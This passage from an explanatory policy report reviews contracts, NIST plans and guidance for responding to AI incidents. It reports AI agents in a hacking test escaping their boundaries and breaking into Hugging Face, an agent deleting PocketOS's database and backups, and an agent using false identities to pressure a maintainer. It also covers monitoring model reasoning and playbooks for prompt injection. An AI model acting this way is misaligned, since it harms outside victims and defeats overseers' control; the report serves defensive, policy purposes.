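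This duty applies only to incidents that affect a language model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The benefits file leak qualifies. A theft of access tokens from the software around the chatbot, as in the Drift case, might not have "affected" the model, although the tokens could open the same files.

Malfunctions are a larger omission. If the chatbot told 3,000 claimants that they had 60 days to appeal when they had 30, the 72-hour rule probably wouldn't apply, because no data leaked and no attacker changed anything. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards. That would help if an update had caused the error, but not if the chatbot had been giving the wrong deadline since launch. In NIST's terms, the clause covers attacks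 on AI much better than harm from misuse or malfunction.

The provisions on evidence are useful but incomplete. Contractors must preserve records for 90 days after an incident. The March draft required them to keep logs, forensic images (exact copies of storage) and other traces of the incident for at least 90 days "from a security incident". The stated purpose was to help law enforcement. In that draft, GSA set no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs before an incident, so some earlier records might already be gone.

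GSA has also changed its definition of the outputs that belong to the government. In March, the definition included logs and metadata, except for purely technical data such as processing times. The final version excludes logs and metadata. An agency still owns the prompts it submits and the answers it receives, which are a large part of what an investigator needs, but it has a weaker claim to the records that connect them, such as which tool the chatbot called and when.

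Another provision partly makes up for this. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that systems that reason, retrieve documents or act as agents must give the government a summary of the steps they record and an audit trail that the agency's own software can collect. If the benefits agency copied this trail every night, it would depend much less on the host's goodwill after an incident. But the duty covers only recorded steps. The March draft was more specific, requiring links to sources, excerpts from them and the reasons for choosing one model over another.

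The clause also requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including backups, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If the agency discovers the leak on 20 March and the contract ends on 31 March, the contractor would have to preserve some records until June but delete the government data in them immediately. Cancelling a contract over an incident could create the same conflict, so before ending the contract, the officer should order the contractor in writing to keep the evidence.

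GSA kept the government's right to run automated tests of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias. This is narrower than a right to inspect a vendor's records, but it could help investigators, because the agency could replay a message from an incident many times if the same model is still running. The contractor must normally give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. If the model's provider is withdrawing it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the provider's notice. These notices might give investigators time to finish their tests.

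The March draft also gave the government a right to request documents showing how a system works and its known limitations. By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A vendor could reasonably use such an exception to protect its model's design, but could also use it to withhold an embarrassing test result. An agency in the middle of an incident would have little time to argue.

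GSA gave contacts the least attention. In March it specified whom a contractor must notify, but did not require the contractor to name anyone who could stop the system at night. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that under the June draft, contractors had 120 days from starting work to disclose which models they used and the companies behind them, unless the contract set another date. If an incident occurred in the second month, the agency could therefore have no list of companies to call. GSA has since dropped its definitions of the supply-chain roles but still refers to those roles in the clause, so it is less clear who belongs on such a list.

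The agency also needs its own contact. Government data must generally stay on agreed premises or in government-authorised cloud services unless the contracting officer consents in writing. If the host wants to send Tuesday's conversation to the developer for diagnosis on a Saturday, it may first have to reach that officer for consent. The parties could agree in advance which records the host may share in an emergency, and with whom.

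### The White House memorandum

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It is addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies, so it applies to vendors only through the contracts those agencies sign. GSA cited the memorandum in the March draft, and Legal 500 still treated it as current policy in October 2026.

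The memorandum covers a purchase from market research to closeout. Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* says it contains directives on monitoring performance, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and intellectual property. These subjects only partly match what the workshop's participants wanted. Performance monitoring is the closest to an audit right. If the benefits agency checked a sample of the chatbot's answers every month, it might notice the wrong appeal deadline without waiting for the vendor to report it.

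Contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in can also help agencies collect evidence. GSA's clause, which follows the same policy, requires contractors to let agencies export their data in standard formats. Agencies can use this to give conversations to an investigator as well as to switch vendors. But a directive on performance or portability doesn't specify when a vendor must report an incident, whom it must notify or how long it must keep logs. Contracting staff have to add those terms, either through GSA's clause or in their own words.

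### The European rule for banks

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain terms in contracts between financial firms, such as banks, insurers and investment firms, and their suppliers of digital services. It applies to digital services generally, not specifically to AI.

Every such contract must require the supplier to help the firm during an incident, either at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. This would be a useful addition to the workshop's list, because a right to logs is worth less if the host can charge whatever it likes to retrieve them. A customer is in a poor position to negotiate that charge during an incident.

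Contracts that support a critical or important function must also include notice periods, reporting duties and contingency plans that the supplier tests. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must have unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier and copy documents critical to its operations. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

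Article 30 is therefore much stronger on audits than GSA's clause. GSA's clause is more exact about notice and preservation, since Article 30 leaves the notice deadline and the retention period to the contract. A bank has good reason to negotiate a short deadline, because it must itself report major incidents quickly to its regulator. Contracts for less important services get only the basic terms, so a bank might have no right to inspect a chatbot that gives opening hours.

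The European law has the same weakness with malfunctions. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. A bank's chatbot that gives customers bad mortgage advice may do neither in the law's sense. A bank that wants notice of such failures would have to ask for it separately.

### What a contract can't provide

Article 30 gives a small bank bargaining power that the online shop in the earlier examples lacks. The bank can tell a supplier that the law forbids it to sign without certain terms, and the supplier hears the same from every other bank in the EU. A shop that pays $200 a month for an AI service will usually have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. It could buy through a trade association that negotiates for many members, or choose a vendor whose standard terms are already good. It can also save the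 prompts and answers that pass through its own systems without negotiating anything, though these records won't show what happened inside the vendor's service.

Even a large buyer can't expect a vendor to share everything. A cloud host's security logs may contain other customers' names and activities, which it has promised to keep confidential. A developer may also fear that explaining a weakness to one customer will help somebody attack the others before it is fixed. These are legitimate reasons to withhold some details for a time, though a vendor can also use them as excuses. An independent auditor could read the full logs and report only what concerns the agency. GSA's requirement to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data should make it easier to extract the right records.

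Enforcement is slow compared with an incident. GSA's clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, which protects claimants but doesn't produce a missing log. GSA has also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting a system down after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The prospect of losing future government business is probably a stronger reason for a large cloud company to cooperate.

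The claimant whose file went to a stranger has no contract with the reseller, the host or the developer. The agency can promise in its privacy policy to inform claimants, and can require its vendors to supply the facts it needs to do so. But people usually can't enforce a contract they aren't party to. Federal purchasing clauses also don't help anyone harmed by a system that no government agency bought.

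## NIST's planned guidance and what exists already

Of the five gaps, vendor contracts get the least attention in the plan that NIST set out in IR 8621. ExecutiveGov reports that the plan has six areas but doesn't number them. Going by its account and MeriTalk's, they are roughly these:

1. NIST will set up a community of interest, where government, industry, universities and standards bodies can compare experiences and suggest priorities. It will also convene Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, within the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with the agency.
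2. It will update SP 800-61, the incident response guide.
3. It will examine how monitoring and logging need to change, which may lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs.
4. It will do the same for information sharing, where the existing guide is SP 800-150.
5. It will develop common concepts and practices for tracing and observing what AI systems do.
6. It will keep looking for new gaps, using exercises, real incidents, feedback and advances in the technology.

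Someone who counted the community and the task group separately, and treated logging and information sharing as one area, would also arrive at six.

Some of this work had started before NIST published the plan. The plan includes a document of voluntary principles for incidents in which agents take unintended actions during training and evaluation. This description matches the practices NIST issued with the NSA and CISA on 16 October, 17 days before IR 8621 came out. ExecutiveGov reported that members of Task Group 8 had already commented on those practices, but IR 8621 still describes convening the group as a plan. NIST probably wrote that part of the report before October.

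MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines, and NIST's announcement of 2 November gave none either. The last revision of SP 800-61, which gives a rough idea of the pace, took a year to go from a draft in April 2024 to the final version. If NIST released a draft of the AI update in April 2027 and again took a year to finish it, the final version would arrive almost two years after the workshop.

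### The plan and the five gaps

| Gap | Planned work that bears on it | Document NIST has named |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Study of monitoring and logging; traceability and observability; Task Group 8 | SP 800-92, as a possible update |
| Evidence | The same study, which covers events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data, and forensic evidence | SP 800-92, as a possible update |
| Access and containment | Task Group 8; guidance on incidents involving agents | None specifically |
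| Reporting | Study of information sharing and reporting | SP 800-150, as a possible update |
| Vendor contracts | Clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users | None |

The update of SP 800-61 could touch all five. For access, NIST also has work outside this plan, including the October principles on agents' identities and a concept paper from February. David Soto, the security chief at the firm Trellix, still described the government's efforts on agents as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

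SP 800-92 dates from 2006, and NIST released a draft revision in 2023, so it was already updating its advice on logs before anyone asked it to cover prompts and tool calls. SP 800-150 will be harder to adapt. NIST wrote it in 2016 to help organisations share information about attackers, such as their methods and the internet addresses they use. The false tip to the Philadelphia police had no attacker, so a report on it would need different fields. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, suggests suitable fields for near misses: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the available evidence, how the operator contained it, and its effects.

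A clear statement of responsibilities from NIST would help buyers write contracts, even without sample clauses. If NIST wrote that a cloud host should keep prompts for 90 days, the benefits agency could copy that into its next order, though it would still have to persuade the reseller and the host to accept it. Congress may act on a small part of this before NIST does. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

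### Part A and a possible Part B

NIST is considering splitting SP 800-61 into two parts, with cybersecurity incidents in Part A and misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions in Part B. This split resembles the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon proposed at the May workshop.

Splitting the guidance into two parts would let NIST finish Part A, the easier one, first. Part A can build on a federal definition of an incident and decades of practice, while NIST has yet to decide which harms Part B should cover. The split would also officially include malfunctions in the guide that security teams already use.

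However, NIST has called Part B only a possibility, and may limit it to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Part B might then not cover a benefits chatbot that gives 3,000 claimants the wrong appeal deadline, because that error doesn't threaten national security or public safety in the usual sense.

Some incidents would also need both parts. In May 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. IT Brew reports that the chief executive attributed this to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Nobody attacked PocketOS, so the event belongs in Part B. But the obvious repairs, narrowing the agent's permissions and keeping backups where it can't reach them, are ordinary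 security work that Part A would presumably describe.

The July break-in would fall under one part of the guidance for Hugging Face, which suffered an intrusion, and another for OpenAI, whose own agents acted in a way it did not intend. MeriTalk describes Part A as covering cybersecurity incidents "involving AI systems", which includes an agent attacking someone else, as the May label, "Attacks on AI", did not. NIST should keep the wider wording. Otherwise, a company that an agent breaks into would have to look for advice under malfunctions, even though the agent may be working exactly as its operator expects.

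It is also unclear how detailed either part will be. NIST removed most step-by-step advice from SP 800-61 in 2025 because it went out of date too quickly, and advice on AI agents would do so even faster. But much of what participants wanted was detailed, such as which records to keep and which permissions to revoke. MeriTalk reports that related guidance would cover incidents involving training and testing data, models, agents, infrastructure and the AI supply chain. NIST will probably have to put the detail in those documents, which it can replace more often.

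### Ten practices for AI developers

The October document is the first of the new guidance to appear. It is 14 pages long, voluntary, and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA singled out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, which fairly describes the agents in OpenAI's hacking test. The table compares some of the document's advice, as National Law Review summarises it, with what happened in that test.

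| Stage | Practices | Some of the advice | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Expect agents to find and exploit weak points; allow network access only to listed addresses, through a monitored gateway | Agents got out through a shared server for installing software |
| Detect | 3–4 | Monitor the model's reasoning as well as machines and networks; attack your own monitors to test them | OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning didn't cover research runs |
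| Respond | 5–6 | Shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones; preserve evidence | On 27 June, staff let the test continue |
| Recover | 7 | Before restarting, confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | OpenAI rebuilt one server and restarted, and agents got out again within a day |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify the people affected, then government, and inform the public where appropriate | OpenAI didn't discover its part in the break-in until 20 July |

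The match is close partly because the agencies wrote the practices after a summer of such escapes. It shows that the agencies learned from those cases, but not whether the practices would stop a different escape.

Several practices address problems specific to AI. Developers should plant "canaries", decoys that no agent should touch, so that any contact with one shows that an agent has left its boundaries. They should treat what a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor. When they use AI to analyse an incident, a model from a different family should check the findings. METR's investigation at OpenAI was weak on this point because its AI readers ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

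The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" for incidents that happen while a model is still learning. The model can learn from the developer's repairs, so the agencies want procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, and the developer should record the decision to restart and the risk it accepted. In July, that would have forced somebody senior at OpenAI to ask why the server had failed. Frances Green, writing in National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer took reasonable care, which would give them some force in court even though they are voluntary. Green also notes that they don't address legal privilege, the rule that can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. A developer may therefore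 hesitate to write a frank report of what went wrong.

### Do the practices neglect outside victims?

In TechRadar, a co-founder of Mitiga argues that the practices serve a handful of AI laboratories and leave out tens of thousands of other companies. None of the organisations that agents broke into was training or testing an agent at the time, so the document offers them little guidance. The co-founder counts more than 80 incidents, while the laboratories have described roughly 30.

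This complaint goes too far where it concerns what developers should do for victims. Under Practice 8.1, developers should notify affected parties, as the writer acknowledges. According to National Law Review, those parties include organisations whose systems an agent used to reach another target, and developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Those transcripts would have been very useful to Hugging Face on 13 July.

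The criticism is fairer about what victims should do for themselves. Eurasia Review describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July, in which agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The October practices are written for organisations in the institute's position, and would not have helped the maintainer work out who was applying the pressure or how to complain.

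The writer also objects that Practice 3.2 lists four layers to monitor (the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network) but leaves out identity, meaning the tokens and accounts through which an agent acts. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, thought identity was the strongest part of the document, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises a sponsored article. Both can be right, because the practices tell developers to limit agents' access and revoke credentials, but Practice 3.2 doesn't list identity as something to monitor. The omission matters to a company that rents an agent, because the company's own sign-in logs may be its only independent record.

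Practice 6.4 limits revocation to credentials "under the organization's control". The limit is hard to avoid, since OpenAI couldn't change Hugging Face's passwords, but it means that a victim has to act quickly once it learns of a leak. Lebanon24 gives the example of OpenCode, a coding service that told some users in October that their keys for AI providers had leaked. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder could cancel a key, and they might not have known that it had leaked.

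Companies that use agents have other official advice. On 1 May, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It makes over 100 recommendations to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, such as starting with low-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

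A company that uses no AI agents can treat a break-in by an agent as an ordinary intrusion and follow the existing SP 800-61, so less advice is missing than the criticism suggests. The victim still needs to know how to recognise an agent, how to reach its developer at night, what records to request, and what to look for afterwards. The Mitiga writer's list is a reasonable start. It includes searching for notes that one agent has left for others, which a responder used to human intruders might not think to do.

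### Guides a responder can use now

For an attack on an AI system, the most practical starting point is probably the 2025 AI incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It adapts NIST's response cycle to AI, describes the records to collect, and provides playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory. The online shop could use the framework to respond to the planted instruction, but would get less help from it with the agent that confused two customers of the same name.

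The JCDC playbook, the source of NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, has a narrower purpose. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with private companies, and its January 2025 playbook explains how they can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It lists what to include and describes what CISA does with the information. The shop would use it after deciding to share what it knew, and would need another guide for stopping the agent.

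Japan's approach book, AI-IRS, is broader and more abstract. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It therefore proposes testing AI systems for observability and controllability. For the shop, observability means that staff can see why the agent sent the file, and controllability means that they can stop it from sending files without stopping everything else. A company whose system fails both tests may have to shut the whole system down, which is one of the outcomes the institute wants to prevent.

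The book is meant for senior managers and policymakers as well as response teams, and Japan AISI says it isn't a list of best practices. It is therefore more useful for judging a plan in advance than for handling a live incident. Unlike the other two guides, it covers malfunctions as thoroughly as attacks, so the shop might read it first and then use the coalition's playbooks.

Two smaller resources can help a company check whether its plan works. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers HAIWIRE, a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that goes wrong in a high-stakes setting. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has a nine-question self-check. One question is whether the company's plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaks into the company's systems, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". Few plans written before July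 2026 are likely to cover this.

### Senator Markey's investigation board

All of these guides leave the investigation to the companies involved. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026 to change that. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

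ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board would investigate major incidents affecting civilian federal systems and other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. The board could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence, and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

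A subpoena would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. But the board would first have had to decide that a break-in at a platform for sharing AI models was major enough to investigate. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the network alert of 27 June as a near miss, the near-miss system might have received a report about it before any outsider suffered harm.

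On 18 November, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival bill in the House, the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would put a similar board inside CISA, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and that nobody would face liability because of its findings. That protection might make companies more candid. But the board might have to criticise its own agency, because CISA helps respond to major incidents and writes the guidance for them. Markey's independent board would be better placed to do that.

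Coverage of Markey's bill reports only that it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't become law by then lapse, so Markey will almost certainly have to introduce it again. Its chances may then be better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the House bill shows that some Republicans also want an investigation board. The two parties would still have to agree on where to put the board, and President Trump would have to sign the bill and choose the members.
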